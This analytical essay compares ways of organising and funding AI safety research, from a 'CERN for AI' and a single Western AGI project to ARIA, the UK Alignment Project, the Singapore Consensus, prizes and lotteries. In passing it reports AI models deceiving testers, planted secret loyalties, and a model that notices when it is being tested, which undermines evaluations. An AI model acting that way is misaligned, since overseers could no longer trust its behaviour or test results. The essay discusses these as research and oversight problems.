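A shared laboratory would give outside researchers equipment they could not afford, while companies went on building AI. A single project would merge a country's or an alliance's efforts to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people. An international monopoly would have sole rights to the most dangerous work, and its members would forbid that work everywhere else. Advocates differ on the details, but the choices would probably fall to these people:

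| | Shared laboratory | Single project | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Member governments | The governments in charge | Member states, by treaty |
| Problems | Outside researchers, who compete for time on the equipment | Project leaders | The body's directors |
| Methods | Outside researchers | Teams or contractors, within limits the leaders set | The body's staff |
| Verdict on results | Anyone competent who reads the published work | Mostly the project itself, because much of the work would be secret | The body and its member states |

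An argument for one of these proposals is often a poor argument for another. CERN's success as a shared laboratory, for example, is weak evidence that governments could safely build AGI in a single project. The phrase "CERN for AI" makes the proposals easy to confuse because it is used for more than one of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a "CERN for AI" among proposals for an international monopoly, while European officials have used the phrase for a programme of research grants.

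### What CERN controls

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Its member governments set the budget, and its staff build and run the accelerators. Collaborations of scientists, most of whom work for universities elsewhere, propose the experiments, build the detectors and analyse the data. Committees of physicists recommend which proposals to accept. In 2012 two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each, using different detectors on the same accelerator, independently found the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades.

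Separate detectors also help to catch mistakes. In 2011 a team in Italy timed neutrinos, very light particles that CERN had beamed through the Earth, and found that they seemed to travel faster than light. Another team with its own detector in the same laboratory found that they did not, and the original team traced its error mainly to a loose cable. Scientists who share an accelerator can therefore still check each other's results, but the choice of accelerator limits what a generation of physicists can look for.

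Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In their Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words*, they credit CERN's success to six features. CERN has a founding treaty, independence from industry and from any one country, and a council with a scientist and a political delegate from each member. It also has stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting scientists who take what they learn back home.

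Those features aren't enough. ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, also has a treaty, public money and a single site, but is more than ten years behind its original schedule. The list also leaves out the freedom of outside teams to choose their experiments, which is the feature Polanyi would have noticed first.

### An accelerator for AI safety

The equivalent of a particle accelerator would have to be expensive, easy to share and useful to people with rival theories. The closest match is a set of the newest models with their weights, along with copies saved at different stages of training so that a team could see when a model began to deceive its testers. A large computing cluster also fits the description, but researchers with funding can already rent computing power, whereas they can't buy a frontier model whose internals they can examine. A laboratory could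 keep the models on secure computers and let researchers apply for time, as astronomers do with telescopes.

Unlike an accelerator, which lasts for decades, a model is out of date within months. The laboratory would need a steady supply of new models, which it could not afford to train. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Companies would have to supply the models, and probably only a law could make them keep doing so.

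CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI safety laboratory, however, would have to vet its visitors, because stolen model weights could be worth billions, and withhold some findings, such as working methods for removing a model's safeguards. It would also need models from several companies because models, unlike protons, are not all the same.

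These problems of supply and security are serious. But having a central body run the equipment while outsiders choose the experiments still suits alignment and interpretability research well, because nobody knows which approach will work.

### The European Union's plan

Europe's AI scientists campaigned for years for a "CERN for AI". Rueland's *We need a CERN for AI* examines their campaign as an example of how organised scientific interests shape the EU's agenda. Scientists who ask for a laboratory may also get to work in it, so they are an interest group in Stigler's sense, though that doesn't make the laboratory a bad idea.

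Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, the Commission meant to keep this promise with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which links existing facilities across the continent instead of building a central one. The Commission launched a pilot on 3 November 2025 and called it a "virtual institute" in *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025).

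The core of the RAISE pilot is €107 million in research grants. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* also reports €600 million for access to "gigafactories", the very large AI computing centres the EU is planning. RAISE was still in its pilot phase on 31 August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting academics for a board to help steer it, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

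RAISE divides the choices roughly as Britain's quantum programme did. For example, in *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, the European Commission sets materials science as the theme of one call and asks a network of laboratories to help develop a research agenda for it. A group of large European research organisations had wanted firmer direction. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) sets out their proposal for a council that would choose strategic directions and oversee the whole strategy, and for centres of excellence that would work out the programme together.

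Hoos and Irgens rightly say that the EU's initiatives bear little resemblance to CERN. RAISE has no treaty, no central site and no machine that everyone needs. But most of RAISE's users may not want a laboratory like CERN. A biologist who uses AI to study proteins needs computing time and good data, and can get both without moving to another country. Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* recounts that the EU's scientific advisers also proposed a distributed institute and noted that CAIRNE is itself a distributed organisation.

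The greater loss is for safety research. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, would have made trustworthy AI the institution's core mission and pursued it by several routes at once. RAISE includes some research on AI itself, but its official purposes are mostly scientific discovery and European competitiveness. Europe still has no shared laboratory where outsiders can examine the most capable models.

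### One Western project or several

In 2024, an American congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Supporters hope that a single project would end the race between American companies, pool their chips, guard their secrets better and leave time for safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines each of these hopes.

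A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a project can race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also leads companies to look for flaws in each other's models and to publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. They would have less reason to do either within a single project.

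The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of ability in 36 months and Chinese companies in 42. If pooling chips brings the American date forward to 30 months, the project could pause for six months to study its systems and still be six months ahead. But if China merges its own efforts in response and gets there in 36 months, the American lead is six months, as before, and both countries have six months less to learn how to control what they build. It might also be politically difficult to pause a project that governments had created to beat China.

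A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would attack it earlier and harder. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord, whose work is included in the review, concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Rivals would then stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety work.

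Forethought is most worried that a single project would concentrate power. When several companies develop AI, people outside any one of them have the skill to spot its wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. A single project would have no Western rival, would work closely with the American government, and would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Someone inside the project could more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty to a particular leader, because fewer independent experts could detect it.

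Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that merging the companies would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That seems reasonable, since the concentration of power would follow from the merger itself, while the benefits all depend on how China, spies or project managers respond. A merged project would also leave fewer independent approaches to alignment, so a mistaken theory held by its leaders could undermine all of the work.

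A single AI project would be easier to defend if regulation proved impossible, because several companies racing without common rules might well be more dangerous than one cautious project. The case for it therefore depends partly on whether laws like those before Congress would work.

### Safeguards inside a single project

A government might create such a project whatever analysts advise. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should, but proposes seven features that would reduce the danger:

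- rules for reporting dangers quickly to the project's leaders, with protection for staff who dissent;
- risk thresholds beyond which work must pause, and ways for both technical staff and leaders to call a pause;
- a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as training a new model;
- internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks separately from the people managing them;
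- a geopolitics division that follows rival countries and prepares for crises, including an attempt to seize power inside the project;
- research on how countries could verify international limits on AI;
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the project's own research.

The reporting rules show how much the details matter. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever effective computing power, which is adjusted for better algorithms, had grown by a set amount. At the time, OpenAI's policy was to test again after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Under these policies, a 64-fold increase would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

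Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate team for each approach to safety, though teams could merge if one approach looked especially promising. This would protect some variety, but the teams would share an employer, models and confidential reports, so they might make the same mistakes. A researcher who lost an argument would have no comparable project to move to, whereas the three people OpenAI dismissed can at least apply to its competitors.

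The board is the most important safeguard but the least certain to work. Congress would have to give it legal power to approve or refuse the project's main decisions. This power would help if the project's leaders were honest but overconfident, because they would obey a refusal. It would help much less if a president wanted to use the project to stay in power. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

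### An alliance with America in charge

Sharing control among several countries is one answer to that question. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a design based on Intelsat, which countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract out development to one or more companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than there would otherwise be, and ban all frontier training outside the project.

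Countries would vote according to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, or deciding which goals and values its developers should give it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

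Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and its votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only real limit on American power would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. The design therefore adds physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to kill switches, and nobody could decrypt a model's weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

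Forethought tentatively favours this project in its later note, though in its earlier one it judged that a single Western project would probably be harmful. These positions are partly compatible, because a project run by an alliance would spread power more widely than an American one. But Forethought also acknowledges in the later note that well-regulated private development might concentrate power less than an alliance would. The alliance is clearly better than a purely American project, and it is much less clear that it is better than several regulated companies.

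Belfield's comparison of four institutions suggests how governments could get many of the benefits without a merger. Countries would first set national rules for the largest training runs. An international agency would then check that the rules were working, and a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without adequate rules. Only the fourth institution, a partnership of allied governments and companies, would train models itself. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or single countries.

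The first three institutions would leave companies free to try different methods. These institutions depend on chips remaining scarce and easy to track, which is plausible because many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms let people train dangerous models with far less computing power.

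### Sole rights to dangerous work

American officials proposed a similar international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work in 1946. A world authority would control uranium and do all of this work, leaving safe uses to individual countries. The division was meant to make cheating obvious, since inspectors would not need to work out why a country was enriching uranium if no country was allowed to do it for any reason.

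The American financier Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations, where it failed. Hatz attributes the failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. According to one account Hatz reviews, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

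If an AI monopoly began with America in the lead, China could raise the same objection the Soviet Union did. AI also lacks a clear equivalent of enriched uranium, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A monopoly would need either a computing threshold that was lowered as algorithms improved or inspectors who knew what the chips were being used for.

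Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. America could lose, the race could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they built. They point out that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing towards AI far beyond human ability, and that Americans have done most to spread the idea that it is. If China is not racing, an American Manhattan Project could provoke it to start. They are less convincing when they treat China's public behaviour as a guide to its intentions, because a government with a secret programme would also appear not to be racing.

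They doubt that an international monopoly could overcome the obstacles that defeated nuclear control, but think joint safety research might still succeed. No country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. This is a good argument for sharing simple safeguards and test results. Complicated safeguards are harder to share because explaining them can reveal how the protected system works. Sharing is also harder because a method that makes AI more reliable may make it more useful to an army.

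In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew lessons from older international bodies. They found that a central body can have more political influence and saves countries from attending dozens of separate forums, but it can be slow and brittle. The first round of postwar world trade talks, in 1947, took less than a year, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak rules that many will.

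Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies. They were writing about rules, but the warning applies even more strongly to research. Countries can amend a bad rule, but if a monopoly chooses the wrong approach to alignment, nobody else will have been allowed to develop the alternative on the most capable systems. Forethought's design for an allied project partly addresses this risk by making its treaty temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

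### OpenAI's proposals for an international body

In 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation for AI. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). On 8 June Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should help coordinate the leading AI efforts and enable the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

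Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. As SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports, he proposed a forum of governments and independent experts that would set standards, assess the abilities and risks of AI models, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He drew on examples including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and global aviation safety rules.

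On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

OpenAI and its rivals would still choose their own problems and methods under this proposal, so it would not create a single project or a shared laboratory, even though it mentions coordinating efforts. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The forum would not have sole rights to dangerous work either. It would mainly give independent experts a say in judging how capable and how risky a model is. Companies are least suited to make that judgment themselves, so it is a sensible place for central authority.

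OpenAI would benefit from parts of the plan, since a forum that distributed American AI to cooperative countries would also find customers for it. Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Inspectors can visit a uranium plant, but SiliconANGLE notes that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. The forum's experts would need access to unreleased models and their training records, and the forum would need a way to penalise companies that refused. Withholding technology might work on a country that buys AI from American companies, but it would have little effect on OpenAI, which makes its own.

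## Central goals with free choice of methods

An international forum that judged how risky AI models are would centralise the verdict and leave companies to choose their own methods. Research funders often do nearly the reverse, fixing an aim, letting researchers decide how to pursue it and leaving other scientists to judge the results. They have several ways of doing this, which put different people in charge of choosing the problems:

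| | Aim | Problem | Method | Verdict on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | The agency | The manager | Research teams, unless the manager steps in | The manager decides who keeps the money, other scientists what is true |
| Published agenda with open competition | The funders | Applicants, guided by the agenda | Applicants | Other scientists |
| Agenda agreed by experts | The organisers | Experts recommend, funders and researchers decide | Researchers | Other scientists |
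| Prize | The sponsor | The sponsor | Entrants | Judges, or a test fixed in advance |
| Partial lottery | The funder | Applicants | Applicants | Other scientists |
| Facility planned from the bottom up | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Other scientists |

### Programme managers

A *programme manager* is an official with a budget and a goal who picks, changes and stops projects on personal judgement. The model comes from the American defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958 and now called DARPA. Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argued in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that it worked because the organisation was flexible and managers had real authority over their programmes. In their view it suits research that has a definite mission, relies on early-stage technology, and belongs to a field where good ideas often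 go unfunded, conditions that exclude most curiosity-driven science.

The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, an agency the US Department of Energy runs along the same lines. Its managers, who usually serve for three years, ask outside experts to score proposals but don't have to follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could therefore compare the managers' choices with those the scores alone would have produced. For example, a programme on car batteries funded 9 of 74 proposals, and they checked how many of those had one of the nine highest average scores.

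Of 165 completed projects, 55% had scored too low to be selected on reviewers' scores alone. The managers did take the scores into account, since an extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. But among proposals with the same average score, they preferred those that reviewers disagreed about, particularly if one reviewer was enthusiastic. A panel that looks for consensus would tend to prefer proposals that reviewers agreed on.

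The low-scoring projects were about as likely as the others to produce a paper, a patent application or signs of commercial interest, but the comparison is imprecise. The central estimate is that they were about 5 percentage points less likely to lead to a paper, and the data are compatible with anything from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe what the high-scoring proposals that the managers turned down would have achieved. The study suggests that discretion did no great harm in the short run, but it doesn't show whether the managers chose better than a panel would have.

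Managers can also correct their choices later. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, note that the law requires ARPA-E's managers to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that staff changed projects often, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than others that ended up the same size. This is consistent with managers being able to spot failures, though a team that knows its money is running out may also stop writing papers. Managers were more lenient than the model's reputation suggests, since the 165 projects ran for an average of 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2 and cost an average of 11% more than planned.

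The value of stopping projects early depends on how often the manager is wrong. Suppose each project costs £1 million a year for three years and one in five would succeed. With £30 million, a funder can complete ten projects and expect two successes. If a manager stops 60% of projects after the first year, the average cost falls to £1.8 million, so the funder can start nearly 17 with the same money. If the manager never stops a good one, the funder can expect more than three successes. If the manager stops 40% of the good ones, the expected number is two, the same as without stopping any. Stopping 60% at random would reduce it to 1.3. An engineer can often tell after a year whether a battery is improving, but a manager of alignment research may well make enough mistakes to lose the advantage.

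The longer-term results from ARPA-E are mixed. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes a comparison of 25 start-ups that won grants in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups. The winners patented at twice the rate, but fared no better as businesses than start-ups that had never applied. The agency's first director, Arunava Majumdar, replied that its job was to do research, not to create businesses. David Danielson, its first programme director, preferred to count companies worth more than $1 billion. Both positions are reasonable, but a manager should choose the measure at the start, because it is easy to find a flattering one once the results are in.

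### A British programme that changed course

Britain's ARIA adopted the same model. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer. He wanted to show that AI could run something like an electricity grid under mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" would check the guarantee before the AI could act. He hoped a successful demonstration would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

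In 2025 ARIA was about to close applications from teams that would develop specialised AI for the programme. By then frontier models had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations four or five times in a row, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling two colleagues that the competition would probably have no winner. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive soon agreed.

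ARIA moved the £18 million to *formal verification*, mathematically proving that a system meets a written specification. It also dropped a planned call for uses in physical systems such as energy grids, though projects already under way continued. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, says the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its latest call, open until 1 July 2026, sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to test them as an attacker would, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

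A review panel would probably not have abandoned a competition this quickly. The decision looks right, because paying for skills that companies were about to develop would have wasted much of the money. But some applicants had presumably prepared bids for nothing, and the programme will now provide much less evidence about whether gatekeepers work on physical systems. The decision also rested on a forecast by Dalrymple and a few colleagues. He at least published his reasons and the measurements behind them, so outsiders can check whether he was right.

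Formal verification is a good subject for a programme manager because a small, trusted program can check a proof, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to take the word of ARIA or the team it funds. People still have to judge the specification, though, because a fully verified firewall may let through an attack that its specification doesn't cover.

### The Alignment Project

Other funders publish their aims and invite anyone to compete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project must address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. The agenda lists narrower questions by discipline, so that economists and complexity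 theorists, for example, can find questions in their own fields. It also invites proposals on problems it does not list, so applicants have much more freedom than they would under a programme manager.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the coalition's total funding grew to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives, and researchers at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, roughly a third of the coalition's total.

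For the first stage of selection, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to describe the problem in no more than 500 words and allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. If AISI kept to that timetable, it sorted more than 100 proposals a day, which left little time to understand an unfamiliar idea. It judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team.

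Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final versions. Sponsors can show newcomers, such as economists, how their work bears on AI, but they can also nudge applicants towards the same view of the field. AISI could compare the first and final versions of the 101 proposals to see whether they became more alike. AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, subject to reports on agreed milestones. This protects public money but gives researchers less room to change direction than Hughes investigators have.

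Anthropic and Amazon were among the original funders, and the UK government announced in February 2026 that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined them (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, including ideas that would matter if today's methods stop working. It also says that its grant does not influence selection and only pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. OpenAI joined five months after applications closed, which supports this claim. But the application guidance allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. To rule out company influence, an outsider would need to know which funders did so and whether it changed any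 decisions.

The project's advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. UK AISI lists Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which need not involve choosing grants. The field is also so small that few experts lack such ties. Still, Alvin Weinberg's complaint about oceanographers judging oceanography applies here. AISI could address it by publishing who took part in each decision.

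In February AISI planned to open a second round of the project in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Stopping like this is particularly damaging to a fund that tries to attract people from other fields, because an economist who spends two years learning about alignment needs some prospect of another grant.

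### The Singapore Consensus

Experts can also agree on priorities without controlling any money. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore for two days to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. They included staff of rival companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. The meeting produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

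A small team of writers updated the previous year's text, which drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio, and on other lists of research priorities. They sent the draft to a steering committee and to everyone at the conference, and revised it over several rounds to keep the points most people agreed on.

Bengio and colleagues call three areas of research critical in the light of the past year:

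- preventing the misuse of AI and making society more resilient to it, since new models have raised the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%;
- making open models safer, as these are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones;
- testing and controlling AI that resists oversight.

An example of the third is a model that notices when someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that one of Anthropic's models so often said it was being tested that Apollo's results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

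American and Chinese companies agreed on a remarkable amount, partly because they did not have to choose between priorities. The text also sets out priorities in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but gives no guidance on how to divide a budget between them or what to stop funding. Someone with £10 million and 70 good proposals would learn only that nearly all of them matter. Experts can be more decisive. About every ten years, American astronomers rank the large facilities they want, which disappoints many of their colleagues.

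The process also filters out ideas that only a few people believe in, and a neglected approach would start as one of these. Because everyone commented on the same draft, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each person had written a list beforehand. The organisers could easily ask for such lists next time and publish how much the lists differed.

The Consensus leaves out policy research entirely. It also emphasises "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors can share without giving up much. That is a sensible place to begin cooperating, but companies may most neglect the research that would require them to give something up. The text does go beyond what companies would have wanted, since it calls for secure access for independent testers and for ways to show outside authorities how companies use AI internally.

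Its most useful passage may be a warning about the limits of research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". For example, they consider the science of preventing AI from producing sexual abuse images fairly mature, and say the main challenges are setting common standards, getting companies to adopt them, and making safeguards harder to remove. Only the last is mostly a research problem. A government that responded to the others with more grants would be paying for work that companies could ignore.

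The Royal Society's list of neglected subjects in the 1940s had little effect because universities could ignore it. The Singapore text has the same weakness, although several of the people who wrote it advise or work for funders. A fair test would be to check in 2028 whether the share of grants going to its three urgent areas has risen by more than that year's news coverage would explain.

### Prizes

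The sponsor of a prize chooses the problem and pays only for success, so anyone with a good method can win, whatever their record. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course. Both the sponsor and the entrants could see who had succeeded.

Few researchers have tested prizes experimentally. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021), Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons describe a contest they ran with a large life sciences company. Some entrants competed for a single prize and others for the same amount divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced more novel work. The result helps a sponsor design a prize, but the experiment did not compare prizes with grants.

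Prizes are a poor way to pay for expensive research. If ten equally good teams compete for £1 million, each can expect to win £100,000 on average. A team that would have to spend £200,000 should stay out unless it has another reason to do the work. The teams that enter will often be companies with money to spare rather than small groups that need funding in advance.

The harder problem for AI safety is deciding who has won. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when a false answer would please people more. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000. None solved the problem. The center's own researchers looked for cases in which each idea would fail, and rewarded the promising ones. The contest got many people thinking about the problem for only $274,000, including smaller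 awards, but it gave the sponsor as much power over the result as any grant committee has. A prize for stealing a model's weights from a test system would leave much less to the judges' discretion.

### Partial lotteries

Lotteries address a different weakness of review panels, which can barely rank good proposals. In 2011, Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke showed how much luck is involved by repeatedly resampling panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's main funder of medical research. About 9% always won funding, 61% never did, and the other 29% won or lost depending on which scores were drawn.

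In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject the weak proposals, may fund the outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants, 63% found it acceptable for these grants, but only 40% supported it for other kinds. Most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The British Academy began a trial with small grants in 2022 and reported early signs that applicants and winners were more diverse. These results don't show whether the research is any better.

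A lottery can help answer that question, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. The Alignment Project could have funded the best 30 of its 101 shortlisted proposals and drawn lots for another 30 places among the next 50. Three years later, AISI could have compared the 30 lottery winners with the 20 losers to learn how much its money had achieved. With such small groups, AISI would detect only a large effect, but it would learn more than by following the winners alone.

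### Building from the bottom up

In all these arrangements, a funder, a sponsor or the organisers of a meeting set the aim. Some people want AI safety researchers to choose the aim themselves and then ask governments to fund the work. Weinberg popularised the term *big science* for research that needs large teams and expensive equipment. Governments directed some of it, such as the atomic bomb project, but telescope and particle accelerator projects often began with scientists who wanted an instrument that none of them could afford alone.

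The bottom-up proposal starts with small collaborations between people who do not normally work together, such as a physicist, an engineer who tests AI models and an official who writes safety rules. They might examine a single assumption in a safety case. The historian Peter Galison called such meeting points *trading zones*, because people from different scientific cultures develop a simplified common language there. As the groups multiplied, they would share tools and results. Eventually they might ask governments for a shared laboratory with access to companies' models and a purpose broad enough to include rival approaches.

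This would protect variety better than a government project with one goal. It would also bring in basic scientists, who now have little reason to work on safety because their own fields reward other things. But the proposal is still a plan, so there are no results to judge.

Its supporters accept that universities are unlikely to organise themselves in this way soon, and that an AI disaster or a race between countries would probably produce a government project first. The astronomers' experience suggests how long it could take. They ranked what is now the Rubin Observatory first among large ground-based projects in 2010, and it released its first images in 2025. Scientists also disagree about priorities. When American particle physicists wanted a giant accelerator, some prominent physicists in other fields told Congress that the money would do more good elsewhere. Congress cancelled the accelerator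 in 1993, largely because its cost had soared.

The small collaborations are the best part of the proposal, since they are cheap and would be useful even if no laboratory followed. The Alignment Project's grants to economists are already a step toward them. The laboratory would need the companies' cooperation, which the proposal assumes they would give because the research would benefit them. They might cooperate on basic science, but they have less to gain from helping outsiders find faults in their products.

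### Speed, variety, accountability and capture

Of these arrangements, a programme manager can change direction fastest. ARIA stopped a competition within days, perhaps hours, of the idea coming up. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to its first awards, which is quick for a public funder but long enough for companies to release new models. The Singapore text appeared within two months of the meeting, though it directed no funding. A sponsor can start a prize quickly but can't control when somebody wins it.

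The variety of research that gets funded depends as much on how many people choose as on the rules they follow. One manager can deliberately fund rival approaches, as ARPA-E's managers say they do, but if the manager misunderstands the problem, the mistake will affect them all. Open competition draws on the ideas of hundreds of applicants before a small group narrows them down. A lottery helps at that last stage because it gives proposals that divide the reviewers a chance without requiring anyone to champion them. Several arrangements can also depend on the same person's judgement. Bengio, for example, chairs the report behind the Singapore Consensus, helped to steer the Consensus, and advises the Alignment Project. His views may well be right, but a funder that consults all three does not get three independent opinions.

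Accountability is simplest with a manager, because everyone knows whom to blame. ARPA-E's short terms limit the damage one person can do, but a manager may leave before the results are known, as Dalrymple's change of role shows. It is harder to tell who is responsible for the decisions of a coalition of 16 funders or for a text with more than 100 contributors. In both cases, a published record of who decided what, and who disagreed, would help a lot.

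A single manager is probably the easiest arrangement for a company to capture, since the company has only one person to persuade. An open competition has more people to persuade, but a company can join it as a funder and help write the rules. Nobody can lobby a random draw, so anyone who wanted to influence a lottery would try to change its entry rules. Prizes can be influenced through the test that decides who wins, because a sponsor that makes AI models could reward progress on faults it has nearly fixed.

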